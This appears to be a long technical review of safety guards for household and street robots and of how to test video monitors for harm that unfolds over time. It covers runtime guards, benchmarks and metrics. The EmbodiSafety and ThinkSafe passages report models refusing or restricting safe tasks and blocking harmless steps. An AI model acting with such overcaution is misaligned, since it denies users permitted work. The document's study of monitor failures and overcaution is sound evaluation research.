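A rule checker can't detect a hazard that nobody wrote down. *SafeMind* measured the effect of such gaps by testing one agent with several sets of 300 written rules. When all the rules came from tasks with dangerous instructions, the agent behaved safely in 65.5% of tasks that required it to work out a safe order of steps, compared with 77.6% when the 300 rules were of mixed types. With only rules about the order of steps, its safety rate on dangerous instructions was 32.4%, compared with 56.2% for the mixture.

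Some rules are hard to write. *SafeMind* left time limits out of its rule collection because they depend so much on context. For instance, how long a robot may take to cook rice depends on the type of rice and the heat, so a single fixed limit would not work.

A correct safety rule can also fail because the robot doesn't see the relevant objects. *SENTINEL* tested a rule that a lit candle must stay at least half a metre from anything flammable. GPT-5 attempted 20 candle tasks five times each and never completed one safely. *SENTINEL* then added a simple safeguard that put out the candle whenever a flammable object came into view nearby. It worked when a towel was in front of the robot, but it failed in most of the tasks, often because the towel or toilet paper was outside the camera's view. Putting out the candle would also be the wrong response if the user had asked for candlelight.

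### Guards that check each action

*SENTINEL* examines runs after they finish. A runtime guard checks each action just before the robot performs it and can block it or change the plan. *RoboSafe* looks back over recent steps and ahead to the next one.

For the look back, a vision-language model reads the user's instruction at the start of the task and infers up to three kinds of requirement. A prerequisite must happen before a risky action, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before turning the microwave on. An obligation must follow within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove. An adjacent action must follow immediately. Each requirement has a trigger, a response and a step limit, so it works much like the stove machine. If the robot is about to violate a requirement, the guard inserts the missing action, then lets the robot resume its original plan.

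To look ahead, the guard lists what the camera shows and retrieves the three most relevant examples from a memory of past cases. It uses them to write a short test for the proposed action. A Python program runs the test, and the guard blocks the action if it fails. For example, "Turn on the microwave" passes if there is food inside and fails if there is a fork.

*RoboSafe* tried the guard on three agents that used GPT-4o, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the guard's model:

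| Average over three agents | No guard | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous single-action tasks carried out | 84.1% | 4.8% |
| Long tasks with a safe plan | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Long tasks carried out safely | 8.0% | 32.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 96.2% | 89.0% |

The guard stopped nearly all the dangers visible at the moment of action, while modestly reducing performance on harmless tasks. It was much less effective when the danger lay in a sequence. Even with the guard, the agents produced no safe plan for almost two-thirds of the long tasks, although some of these failures were probably ordinary planning mistakes rather than missed hazards. Each agent's results are all multiples of 2%, which suggests there were only about 50 long tasks.

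The four other guards in the comparison didn't help with long tasks. ThinkSafe, the best of them at stopping single dangerous actions, reduced the share of safe plans from 10% to 6%. *RoboSafe* attributes this to its tendency to block harmless steps. Blocking is also the wrong remedy for an omission. A robot that has left the stove on needs to go back and turn it off, and blocking its next step would leave the stove burning.

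RoboSafe's memory has a gap that matters for the parcel example, because it stores only the recent steps of the current instruction. If the request to fetch the parcel counts as a new instruction, the guard may no longer have a record of the stove. A requirement becomes active when the robot proposes the action that triggers it, so the guard would probably also miss a stove that a person had lit. RoboSafe also counts steps instead of minutes, so a robot that waits on the porch for half an hour uses up very little of its step limit.

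*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler guard, which receives one image and one proposed action, decides whether the action is risky, and describes the hazard. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip away is not. The guard's two small versions take 0.54 and 0.72 seconds per decision.

On 329 real photographs paired with actions, the larger version judged risk correctly 54.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general models, 58.4%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would do almost as well. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the same test, so the photographs usually contained enough evidence. The general models' main error was calling harmless cases risky. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 83.3% of them, so using it as a guard would stop a robot from taking most harmless actions.

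The models also missed contamination, crushing and chemical exposure more often than fire or sharp edges. The paper links these misses to the need to reason about causes or time. One image may not be enough to detect contamination, because a knife above a lettuce looks the same whether or not the robot has just used it to cut raw chicken.

The guard's explanation mattered as well as its verdict. Models that received the guard's output and had to choose a safer action chose a suitable one 90.4% of the time when the guard had named both the type of risk and the hazard correctly, but only 28.4% of the time when it had named both wrongly. A robot warned of fire when the danger is an electric shock may take the wrong precaution.

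The three approaches differ most clearly on a lit stove that is behind the robot:

| Checker | What it reads | When it catches the stove |
|---|---|---|
| State machine | The whole log, including object states | If someone wrote the rule and the log shows the stove on |
| RoboSafe | The instruction, recent steps, the current view and the next action | If it inferred the requirement and the stove is still in its memory |
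| EMBGuard | One image and the next action | Only if the stove is in the image |

Choi, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the same example, a lit stove outside the camera's view. Their guard would still be useful alongside a rule checker, because it can detect hazards that no rule covers.

### Knowing when to step in

A monitor can recognise danger and still respond too late. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this timing with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. They used a video generator to turn injury reports from American hospitals into 287 clips, each five to ten seconds long, in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. Five people marked the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. The researchers kept only clips where these times had a standard deviation below one second.

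Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested in September 2025, came within half a second of the average human answer in 56% of the clips. A random guess would do so in roughly 10% to 20%, depending on the clip's length. Its average error was 0.75 seconds. That was a respectable result for a model that is now several generations old, but it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

The test is also easier than live monitoring because the clip already exists, so a model can use the accident at the end to work out when someone should have acted. The half-second margin applies to late answers as well as early ones, so an answer 0.4 seconds after the last useful moment scores as correct, even though a robot that waited that long would have failed to prevent the injury.

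Models were also worse at recognising danger in the clips than in written scenarios. Three leading models identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. GPT-5's accuracy was 40 points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) provides much newer results from a benchmark of 1,092 snapshot tasks, each with one image, and 540 trajectory tasks, each with two to eight frames in order. The model has to choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or adding a precaution. In trajectory tasks, it can also fix a failure itself or call for human help. An answer counts as correct only if the response, the explanation of the risk and the proposed action all pass.

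| Model | Snapshot tasks | Trajectory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 26.9% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 35.8% | 7.8% |

The strongest models scored higher on trajectories, while some small models built for robots did far worse. The two tracks contain different tasks and choices, so the higher scores don't show that the extra frames helped. Removing the earlier frames from the trajectory tasks is a better test, and it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 57.4% to 43.1%.

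The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the earlier frames shuffled, and it scored 44.4%. This was barely better than its score with no earlier frames, so nearly all the benefit of the history came from its order. Some of the loss may have occurred because a shuffled history is misleading, for instance if a spill seems to disappear and come back. Even so, the result is clear evidence that a strong recent model can use the order of events to make safety decisions. The four smaller models in this test scored between 13.1% and 27.4% with the full history, and shuffling changed their scores by at most about one point.

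The leading models mostly erred on the side of caution. Claude Opus 5.5 let the robot proceed in only 3.4% of the trajectory tasks that called for an intervention, but it refused, questioned or restricted 42.1% of those that were safe to continue. It also called for human help in 22.2% of cases that the robot could have fixed itself. Even when GPT-6 Astra had correctly identified the risk and the need for precautions, its proposed handling failed 27.1% of the time.

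Training on 40,000 examples raised a small Qwen model's trajectory score from 13.1% to 27.4%, but the trained model restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks. It also called for help in 55.6% of the cases that the robot could have fixed, up from 7.1%. A video generator produced all the benchmark's images, so none of these scores measures how well the models would handle the blur and poor lighting of a real robot's camera.

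### When the world moves while the model thinks

Most of these tests pause until the model answers. In *RT-SAFE*, by Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), the simulated city keeps moving. Eight models, including several from 2026, guided a robot along 36 routes past pedestrians, vehicles, spills and traffic lights. The researchers ran the most crowded version twice, once pausing the city while the model chose an action and once letting it run.

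| Average over eight models | World paused | World moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions per trip while the model was thinking | 0 | 34.31 |

About 84% of the collisions happened while the model was still computing its next action. Collisions during the robot's own actions also rose, from 3.31 to 6.38 per trip, presumably because the scene had changed since the model's last image. A benchmark that paused the scene during that computation would have missed most of the collisions and ranked the models differently.

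The number of collisions is probably higher than it would be on a real street, where most people would walk around a robot that had stopped. The instructions also differed, encouraging shorter moves in the moving world, which meant more decisions and therefore more time spent thinking. But neither difference is likely to explain a twelvefold increase by itself.

Giving the models more time to reason increased collisions overall. At higher effort settings, collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, but collisions during thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. One model, Fable, advanced 1.69 metres per decision at medium effort and 1.88 metres at higher effort, while its response time grew from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. Training helped more. A model that Xu and colleagues trained on recorded runs had about a ninth as many collisions per 100 metres as one that relied on prompting.

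*RT-SAFE* tests the models that control robots, not separate monitors, but a guard that checks every action also adds delay. The larger EMBGuard model takes 0.72 seconds, during which a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about a metre. *RoboSafe* reports that its guard adds 0.02 seconds per action. That figure probably includes running the finished test but not the call to Gemini that writes the test, which would normally take much longer.

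A state machine adds almost no delay, so it can run all the time while a slower model examines cases that no rule covers. The robot needs something safe to do while it waits. Standing still is usually fine in an empty hallway but not on a pedestrian crossing, and it doesn't help if the robot has left a stove on in another room.

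## How to test a monitor for harm that unfolds over time

Monitors could have earned many of the scores in earlier sections without following events. A monitor can guess from one telling frame, learn that dark car parks tend to appear in crime videos, or react to a blurry recording. A good test removes these shortcuts, so a monitor can do well only by using what happens over time.

### Choosing clips that need more than one frame

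Testers can start with harmful and benign clips from similar cameras. One group of people watches each clip as ordinary video and decides whether it shows harm. A strong image model scores every frame separately for harm. People can't rate every frame, so a second group should see only the frame from each clip that the model scores highest. Both groups should answer the same neutral question, which doesn't mention sequences. Testers then keep the harmful clips that people flag as video but that neither people nor the model can flag from single frames.

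A screen that is too strict would throw away good items. In Cao and colleagues' human study, people blocked about 5% of stills from benign clips. If five people rate a still and one "harmful" verdict removes the clip, that rule would remove about 23% of clips even if their stills contained no evidence of harm. An image model with a 1% false-positive rate on each frame would wrongly flag 62% of 97-frame clips if its errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but testers should still use benign clips to set the rules for both human raters and the image model, for example so that each rule removes no more than 5% of those clips.

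The rejected clips are worth keeping as a separate set. A monitor that gains sensitivity to order but stops noticing guns has not improved.

### Giving each harmful clip a benign partner

Each remaining clip needs partners that resemble it but are harmless. Three kinds are useful, and each isolates something different:

| Partner | What stays the same | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
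| Shuffle | Every frame | Order, and the smoothness of motion | A monitor may react to the jumps |
| Reverse | Every frame, and smooth motion | The direction of events | Some harm survives reversal, and some footage looks impossible |
| Natural benign clip | The place, people and objects, roughly | What happens | The frames are only similar |

Testers should count a monitor as right about a pair only if it flags the harmful clip and passes its shuffled partner. A monitor that ignores frame order gives both clips the same verdict, so it gets 0% of pairs right, as does one that flags everything. Flipping a coin for each clip would get 25% right on average. Testers should shuffle the frames after the monitor samples them, because shuffling the source video could change which frames it samples.

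Shuffling the frames also destroys smooth motion. In the original clip, a hand moves a few centimetres between frames, but in the shuffled clip it jumps across the picture. A tracker may lose the person, or a model may treat the jumps themselves as abnormal. A difference in score between the two clips therefore doesn't prove that the monitor followed the theft.

Two manipulations from *IsoVRBench* can help separate these explanations. The first cuts a video into six segments and rearranges them so that none stays in place, which leaves the motion within each segment smooth. The second keeps 8 to 12 frames in order and holds each one until the next, so the video stutters. The benchmark uses the stuttering version as a separate test of motion quality, but it would also make a good control. If a monitor's score falls as much for held frames as for shuffled ones, jerkiness probably explains the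 drop.

Reversing a clip avoids the jumps, but some harm, such as a fight, is still recognizable backwards. People therefore have to confirm that each reversed clip looks harmless, as most participants did in Cao and colleagues' study. An anomaly detector might also flag reversed footage because it looks strange, for example when people walk backwards or liquid rises into a jug.

The natural benign clip most resembles the footage a monitor will process in use. If the harmful clip shows someone hiding an item in a bag, the benign clip could show a customer returning an item from a bag to the same shelf, on the same camera. Testers can check how well the frames match by training a simple classifier on averaged frame embeddings. If it easily separates the thefts from the returns, the frames reveal the answer without their order, and the pairs need closer matching.

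Testers need different comparison clips when the harm lies in how long something lasts or in a missing step. For loitering, they can cut the clip off before the time limit. For an omission, they can film the same scene with the missing step included, such as paying or turning off the stove. To test the monitor's memory, they can insert more and more ordinary footage between the concealment of an item and the walk past the tills. Swapping two neighbouring frames, as in TimeCatch, is too small a change for this purpose because it rarely affects whether a theft took place.

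### How two existing benchmarks compare

VMDT, the set of trustworthiness tests from November 2025, has a category called temporal risk. Potter and colleagues define it almost exactly as this protocol requires: each frame looks harmless, but the continuous sequence reveals something harmful. However, the definition applies to the prompts, and nobody appears to have checked that the resulting videos meet it. The researchers wrote harmful requests, had GPT-4o polish them, and inspected them by hand. They don't describe screening single frames or pairing the videos with shuffled, reversed or natural counterparts.

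GPT-4o then judged ten frames from each generated video. Its instructions were to judge the frames, but it also received the original request, so it could have inferred the harm from the text. The instructions also limited it to looking for "direct and explicit" harmful content, an odd standard for harm that no single frame shows.

Two researchers reviewed a sample of these verdicts and agreed with 92.9% of those on temporal risk. That is reassuring, but the sample had only 435 responses across 13 categories. Agreement also doesn't show that anyone needed more than one frame to reach a verdict. In one temporal-risk example from Miao and colleagues, whose benchmark VMDT draws on, a benevolent God turns into a vengeful demon, and a still from the end of the clip would presumably show the demon.

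VMDT's temporal-risk category measures how often video generators produce videos whose harm appears only across a sequence of frames, not whether monitors detect it. The half of VMDT that tests models on existing videos has no temporal-risk category. A monitor's score on VMDT clips would therefore be weak evidence that it follows events across frames.

*IsoVRBench*, from October 2026, has much better controls. It tests reward models, which score generated videos so that developers can train better generators. Each of its 8,000 pairs consists of a video and a version with one deliberate change. Because the researchers chose the change, they know the right answer without needing a judge. People confirmed that they could notice each kind of change. They also rated 64 pairs of identical videos and called every one a tie.

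When segments were rearranged, people picked the original 100% of the time. The best of nine reward models did so 60.8% of the time, and six were at or below chance (50%). Two general models acting as judges, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 58.9% and 57.1%. People may have succeeded by noticing the abrupt joins rather than the order of events, so their perfect score doesn't measure understanding of sequences. The models did badly even though they could have used the joins too.

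Increasing the input from four frames to the most each model could accept raised accuracy on rearranged videos by an average of only 1.5 points. The best reward model gained 16.9 points, but GPT-4.1 lost 6.6.

Five published benchmarks did not reliably predict how models ranked on the rearrangement test. The rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.37, and none was statistically significant. With only nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. Two of the benchmarks tracked other tests more closely. TempCompass, which was built to test understanding of time, had a correlation of 0.80 with a test of whether a video matches its prompt. GenAI-Bench ranked the models in the same order as a test of telling a strong generator's videos from a weaker one's. Anyone choosing a model for a monitor should therefore test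 candidates on their own pairs.

### What pooled AUC rewards

Detectors for surveillance footage usually compete on pooled AUC, which compares harmful and benign frames from anywhere in the test set. Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, examined what this number measures on UCF-Crime. If s⁺ is the score of a random harmful frame and s⁻ that of a random benign one, then:

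pooled AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻), with both frames drawn from all test videos

within-video AUC = (1/N) × Σᵥ P(s⁺ > s⁻), with both frames drawn from video v

The sum runs over the N videos that contain both harmful and benign frames. The camera, place and recording equipment are usually the same throughout a video, so a detector can't improve its score by recognising them.

Pooled AUC and within-video AUC can differ widely. Suppose a video of a car park contains a theft, and a detector scores the video's two benign frames 0.8 and its harmful frames 0.7. Eight benign frames from other videos score 0.1. The harmful frames outrank eight of the ten benign ones, so pooled AUC is 0.80. But they rank below both benign frames from their own video, so within-video AUC is 0. Pooled AUC is high only because the detector gives high scores to every frame of the car park, whether or not the theft is happening.

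Abdulaziz and Bondarev kept each detector's scores fixed and changed only which frames they compared. They tested 16 detectors, which build on features from three existing encoders. Here are six of them:

| Detector | Encoder | Pooled AUC | Within-video AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-MoE | I3D | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| DSANet | CLIP | 89.4% | 69.8% |
| TrCLIP-VAD | CLIP | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| π-VAD | VideoMAEv2 | 88.0% | 77.8% |
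| VadCLIP | CLIP | 87.8% | 67.6% |
| PEL4VAD | VideoMAEv2 | 87.6% | 76.8% |

DSANet scores about 1.5 points higher than π-VAD on pooled AUC but eight points lower within videos. A buyer who relied on pooled AUC, the usual metric, would choose the detector that is worse at finding the harmful part of a recording.

The size of this reversal depends on the labels. With labels that combine several people's judgements, DSANet still leads on pooled AUC, by 90.1% to 89.6%, but π-VAD's lead within videos shrinks to 1.4 points (77.0% to 75.6%). Some of the original gap therefore seems to come from where one set of annotators marked the start and end of each event.

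The audit also traced part of the weakness to the detectors' last step. The researchers took the embeddings of labelled harmful and benign segments from a video, averaged each group, and scored each remaining segment by which average it was closer to. With VideoMAEv2's features and no detector, this gave a within-video AUC of 93.9%, while the detectors built on those features scored between 70.4% and 77.8%. No real monitor could match the higher figure, because the method uses the correct labels for the same video, and neighbouring segments are often nearly identical. But the result suggests the features held much more information about the events than the detectors used.

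Within-video AUC leaves out every video without harm, so it can't measure how often a monitor raises false alarms on an ordinary day. It also doesn't test whether a monitor uses the order of frames, because a detector that scores each frame separately can do well on fights and explosions. Testers should report it alongside pooled AUC and compute it on clips that have passed the single-frame screen.

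### Leads too small for the test set to confirm

UCF-Crime has 290 test videos, and researchers often announce improvements of half a point or less on it. Abdulaziz and Bondarev checked whether the test set can support such claims with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 290 videos at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep all the frames of each.
2. Compute both detectors' AUCs on this draw and subtract one from the other.
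3. Repeat 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If that range includes zero, the test set can't be used to determine which detector is better. Scoring both detectors on the same draw matters because a draw with many hard videos lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect.

Resampling should also draw whole videos rather than individual frames. A 3.6-minute shoplifting video at 30 frames a second has about 6,500 frames but shows only one incident. Resampling frames would count that incident as thousands of independent pieces of evidence and make the range far too narrow. For the same reason, a clip's shuffled and reversed versions and its natural partner should stay with it in every draw.

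| Detectors compared | Pairs separated by pooled AUC | Pairs separated by within-video AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 34 of 120 | 53 of 120 |
| Six using VideoMAEv2 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Seven using I3D | 9 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Three using CLIP | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Comparisons between detectors with the same encoder matter most, because researchers usually use them to show that a new method helps. In the I3D group, pooled AUC separated nine pairs, all of which included either one unusually good detector or one unusually bad one. It separated no pairs among the other five detectors. With every encoder, it failed to separate any pair that differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

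Within-video AUC separated more pairs of detectors, mainly because the detectors differ more on that metric, but most of the VideoMAEv2 comparisons were still inconclusive. A larger set of independent videos would help with both metrics.

### Recordings that give away the answer

Abdulaziz and Bondarev also tested how properties of the recording and scene affect detectors' scores on benign frames. They labelled UCF-Crime videos by 12 such properties, including colour, sharpness and the number of people. Every detector gave higher scores to sharper videos and to greyscale ones, which mostly come from infrared cameras at night. For the I3D version of GS-MoE, a greyscale video outscored a colour one 83% of the time. A minimal detector trained on the same encoder features had similar biases, so these seem to come largely from the encoders.

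The researchers found little evidence that the detectors' AUCs are mostly an artefact of recording quality. When they recomputed AUC using only pairs of frames from the same kind of recording, most results changed by a point or less. Harmful and benign frames from a greyscale camera both score higher, so the bias largely cancels out. Colour was the clearest exception, inflating AUC by 2.7 points on average and by 6.9 for one detector.

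A bias that cancels out in AUC can still cause errors in use. If every camera uses the same threshold, a monitor that gives higher scores to greyscale night footage will raise more false alarms on it. Testers should report the false-positive rate for each camera, and for day and night separately.

How well software tracks the people in a video can also reveal whether the video is violent. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Auditing Observation-Quality Shortcuts in the Evaluation of Person-Centered Motion*, used 198 UCF-Crime videos of abuse, assault, fighting and shooting, and 366 normal ones. They trained classifiers on 11 measures of how well the software had detected and tracked people, such as its confidence and how often it lost someone. These measures did not describe what anyone did, but the classifiers still separated violent from normal videos with AUCs of 0.827 to 0.862. Classifiers that used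 people's movements and other motion in the picture scored 0.821 to 0.844.

The researchers then selected violent and normal videos with closely matching averages on all 11 measures. On this matched set, classifiers using motion scored 0.046 to 0.141 higher than those using tracking quality, so motion did add information. The matching was imperfect, since one classifier still did better than chance using tracking quality alone.

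Tracking quality can be a real clue to harm, because a fight makes people overlap and fall, which can break tracks. But a crowded sale can break them too, and a monitor that relies on broken tracks would flag both. An easy safeguard is to train a classifier on recording and tracking quality alone and publish its AUC next to the monitor's.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, tested whether a detector had learned to recognize places instead of events. They trained it on ShanghaiTech, using only normal videos from some scenes and only abnormal videos from others. In new scenes, its AUC was 94.6%. When they tested it on the training scenes but swapped which ones contained abnormal events, its AUC fell to 16.4%, far below chance, and it flagged 44% of the normal frames, evidently because it had learned which places were "abnormal"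 during training.

They then made a harder set of normal videos for UCF-Crime. They selected abnormal training videos, took one frame from each, and had a video generator continue the scene peacefully. At a threshold of 0.5, the PEL detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.5% on the usual test videos to 56.2% on these, and the UR-DMU detector's rose from 1.1% to 18.0%. Some of the rise may come from artefacts in the generated video. Real footage of an ordinary day on the same camera would be a cleaner test, and a shop or station trying out a monitor has plenty of it.

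### Scoring incidents instead of frames

A guard responds to incidents, and frame scores can hide how many false ones a monitor reports. Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Frames to Events*, joined consecutive flagged frames into alarms and matched the alarms to real events by their overlap in time:

overlap = time covered by both the alarm and the event ÷ time covered by either

If a fight lasts from second 10 to second 30 and the alarm lasts from second 20 to second 40, they share 10 seconds and together span 30. Dividing the shared time by the total gives an overlap of 0.33. The alarm counts as correct if the test requires an overlap of at least 0.2 or 0.3, but not if it requires 0.4. Event precision is the share of alarms that match an event, and event recall is the share of events that an alarm matches.

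The same three pose-based detectors that did poorly on real shoplifting had frame-level AUCs between 0.617 and 0.635 on NWPUC, a dataset with 137 abnormal events. With a required overlap of only 0.2, the detectors found 54% to 62% of the events, but more than 90% of their alarms were false.

The choice of threshold explains much of the low precision. The researchers set it where the false-positive and miss rates were equal. On NWPUC both were about 41%, so the detectors flagged about two in five normal frames. Flickering scores, which break one event into many short alarms, seem to have mattered less, since smoothing the scores and discarding very short alarms raised precision only to 10–11%.

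AUC was also a poor guide to which dataset would produce more false alarms. The detectors had lower AUCs on CHAD (0.553 to 0.570) than on NWPUC, but higher event precision (18% to 26%). One likely reason is that 47% of CHAD's test frames are abnormal, compared with 17% of NWPUC's.

Measuring how much an alarm overlaps in time with the harmful event works better for fights than for thefts. A theft may start when someone hides an item and end at the tills ten minutes later, so an alarm raised at the tills would barely overlap with it, even though the alarm is correct and useful. For harm made of separate steps, testers should check whether the monitor raised an alarm about the right person within a set time.

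### Rewarding early alarms

AUC also doesn't measure how early an alarm comes. Liu and colleagues showed this by sorting a detector's frame scores within each abnormal event so that the highest came either first or last. Both orderings had an AUC of 0.900 and the same average precision of 0.486, a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall. But the first would have alerted a guard at the start of an event, and the second near its end.

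Their replacement, latency-aware average precision, gives less credit for late detections. If Δ is how far through the event a detection falls, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its credit is:

credit = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−7(2Δ − 1)))

The credit for a detection is almost 1 at the start, 0.97 a quarter of the way through, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.03 at three quarters. The metric combines the credit for several detections, with the first counting most, and uses the result in place of recall. On this metric, the early version of the detector described above scored 0.783 and the late version scored 0.675.

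Real detectors that score almost the same on the usual metrics can score very differently on the new one. On UCF-Crime, MGFN and RTFM had AUCs of 0.863 and 0.859 and average precision of 0.384 and 0.388. On the new metric, they scored 0.761 and 0.480.

The metric has two drawbacks for harm that unfolds over time. It measures delay as a share of the event's length, so an alarm halfway through a two-second grab gets the same credit as one halfway through twenty minutes of loitering. It also gives the most credit to alarms at the labelled start, when there may not yet be any evidence of harm, so a monitor that flagged every customer who reached for a shelf would appear fast.

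Testers can mark when the harm in each video first becomes recognisable and the last moment when someone could still prevent it. The second mark resembles the judgement that people made for ASIMOV-2.0. Testers can then report the detection delay in seconds and the share of incidents with an alarm between the two marks. An alarm before the first mark should count as a guess, and the matching benign video will show whether the monitor also raises an alarm about innocent people.

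### False alarms per camera-day

A false-positive rate means little until someone multiplies it by the amount of footage. A more useful number is:

false alarms per camera-day = false alarms ÷ (number of cameras × number of days)

Suppose a site has 100 cameras and its monitor checks footage in 10-second clips. That is 8,640 clips per camera each day, or 864,000 in total. Almost all of them are benign, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about 864 false alarms a day, or 8.64 per camera. If the monitor catches four of five real incidents that day, its precision is 4 ÷ 868, or less than 0.5%. At 30 seconds per alarm, a guard would spend more than seven hours a day dismissing false ones.

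To cut the total to ten false alarms a day, the monitor could make no more than one error in every 86,400 clips. Overlapping clips make this target harder to meet, because the monitor makes five times as many decisions if a new 10-second clip starts every two seconds. But a bench that triggers an alarm every ten seconds for an hour is one problem, not 360, so testers should merge repeated alarms about the same thing before counting. They also need continuous footage from ordinary days, because they can't measure false alarms per day from a collection of short, interesting clips.

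### How many clips a test needs

A monitor that catches every harmful clip in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent clips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 30 clips and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clips with no misses. With one miss in n clips, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.7/n, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 470 clips.

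The bound holds only if the clips are independent. A hundred clips of ten actors stealing from one shelf provide about as much evidence as a number of independent clips closer to ten than to a hundred, and the same is true of a hundred renderings of ten prompts. The bound also covers only the kind of harm in the test, so a perfect score on concealment doesn't show how well the monitor detects unattended stoves.

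The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that a monitor raises no more than one false alarm in 86,400 benign clips, testers would need to run it on about 259,000 independent benign clips without a false alarm. That is 30 camera-days of footage, but 30 days from one camera would mostly repeat the same scene, so the footage should come from many cameras, seasons and times of day.

### Keeping the judge apart from the monitor

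Testers often use a model to find harmful clips in a large collection, and the choice of model can determine the test result. If they discard every clip that an image checker flags and then test that checker on the rest, its recall is guaranteed to be zero. If a monitor is built on the same video model that selected the harmful clips, as in Cao and colleagues' test of their order-aware detector, its score partly measures the model's agreement with itself. The models used for screening, labeling and monitoring should come from different developers where possible, and people should make the final decision on each label.

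Selecting test clips by a judge's score also lets in benign clips that the judge flagged by mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the benign ones. It selects 45 harmful clips and about 48 benign ones, so about half the "harmful" test set is actually benign. If the judge's errors are random from run to run, running it again on the selected clips and keeping those it flags twice leaves about 40 harmful clips and 2 benign ones. If it makes the same mistakes every time, rerunning it won't help, and people have to catch the errors.

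When testers choose a prompt because one video generated from it fooled a monitor, that result was partly due to chance. They should generate new videos from the same prompt with different random seeds and report results only for the new videos.

Annotators also disagree about when abnormal events start and end. Liu and colleagues compared four independent sets of labels for the abnormal test videos in UCF-Crime. Agreement on which frames were abnormal was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Start times typically varied by about half a second, but end times varied by almost six seconds because some annotators included the aftermath and others didn't. Delay measured from the start of an event is therefore more reliable than a metric that depends on its end, such as overlap. The researchers recommend computing AUC separately for each annotator and averaging the results.

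The disagreement was worst for theft. On review, the researchers labelled at least 30% of the videos in each of UCF-Crime's stealing, shoplifting and burglary categories as normal. In one of their examples, someone carrying off a T-shirt could be a thief or a member of staff. More careful viewing can't settle such a case, so the label has to come from a source outside the video, such as till records or a staff list. If the monitor doesn't receive that information, testers should leave the clip out or accept "needs checking" as the right answer.

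### Matching each failure to a test

| Failure | Test that exposes it | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor relies on one telling frame | Screen out clips that people or an image model can flag from single frames | Recall on the remaining clips |
| It doesn't read the telling frames | Compare its usual sampling with dense checking | Recall at each sampling interval |
| It ignores order | Shuffled, held-frame and reversed versions | Share of pairs with both verdicts right |
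| It confuses harm with a harmless opposite | Natural benign clips with similar frames | Share of pairs with both verdicts right |
| It forgets earlier steps | Ordinary footage inserted between the steps | Recall for each length of gap |
| It recognises the place or recording | Comparisons within one video, and a classifier that uses only recording and tracking quality | Within-video AUC, and the classifier's AUC |
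| It floods guards with alarms | Continuous footage from ordinary days | False alarms per camera-day, and event precision |
| It raises the alarm too late | Mark when harm becomes recognisable and when prevention is no longer possible | Detection delay, and share of alarms in time |
| Its lead over another monitor is luck | Resample whole videos, using the same draw for both | 95% range of the difference |
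| It passes because the test is small | Count independent incidents | Upper bound of about 3/n after zero misses |
| The judge favours it | Labels from people, and fresh draws of selected items | Recall and false-positive rate on the fresh items |
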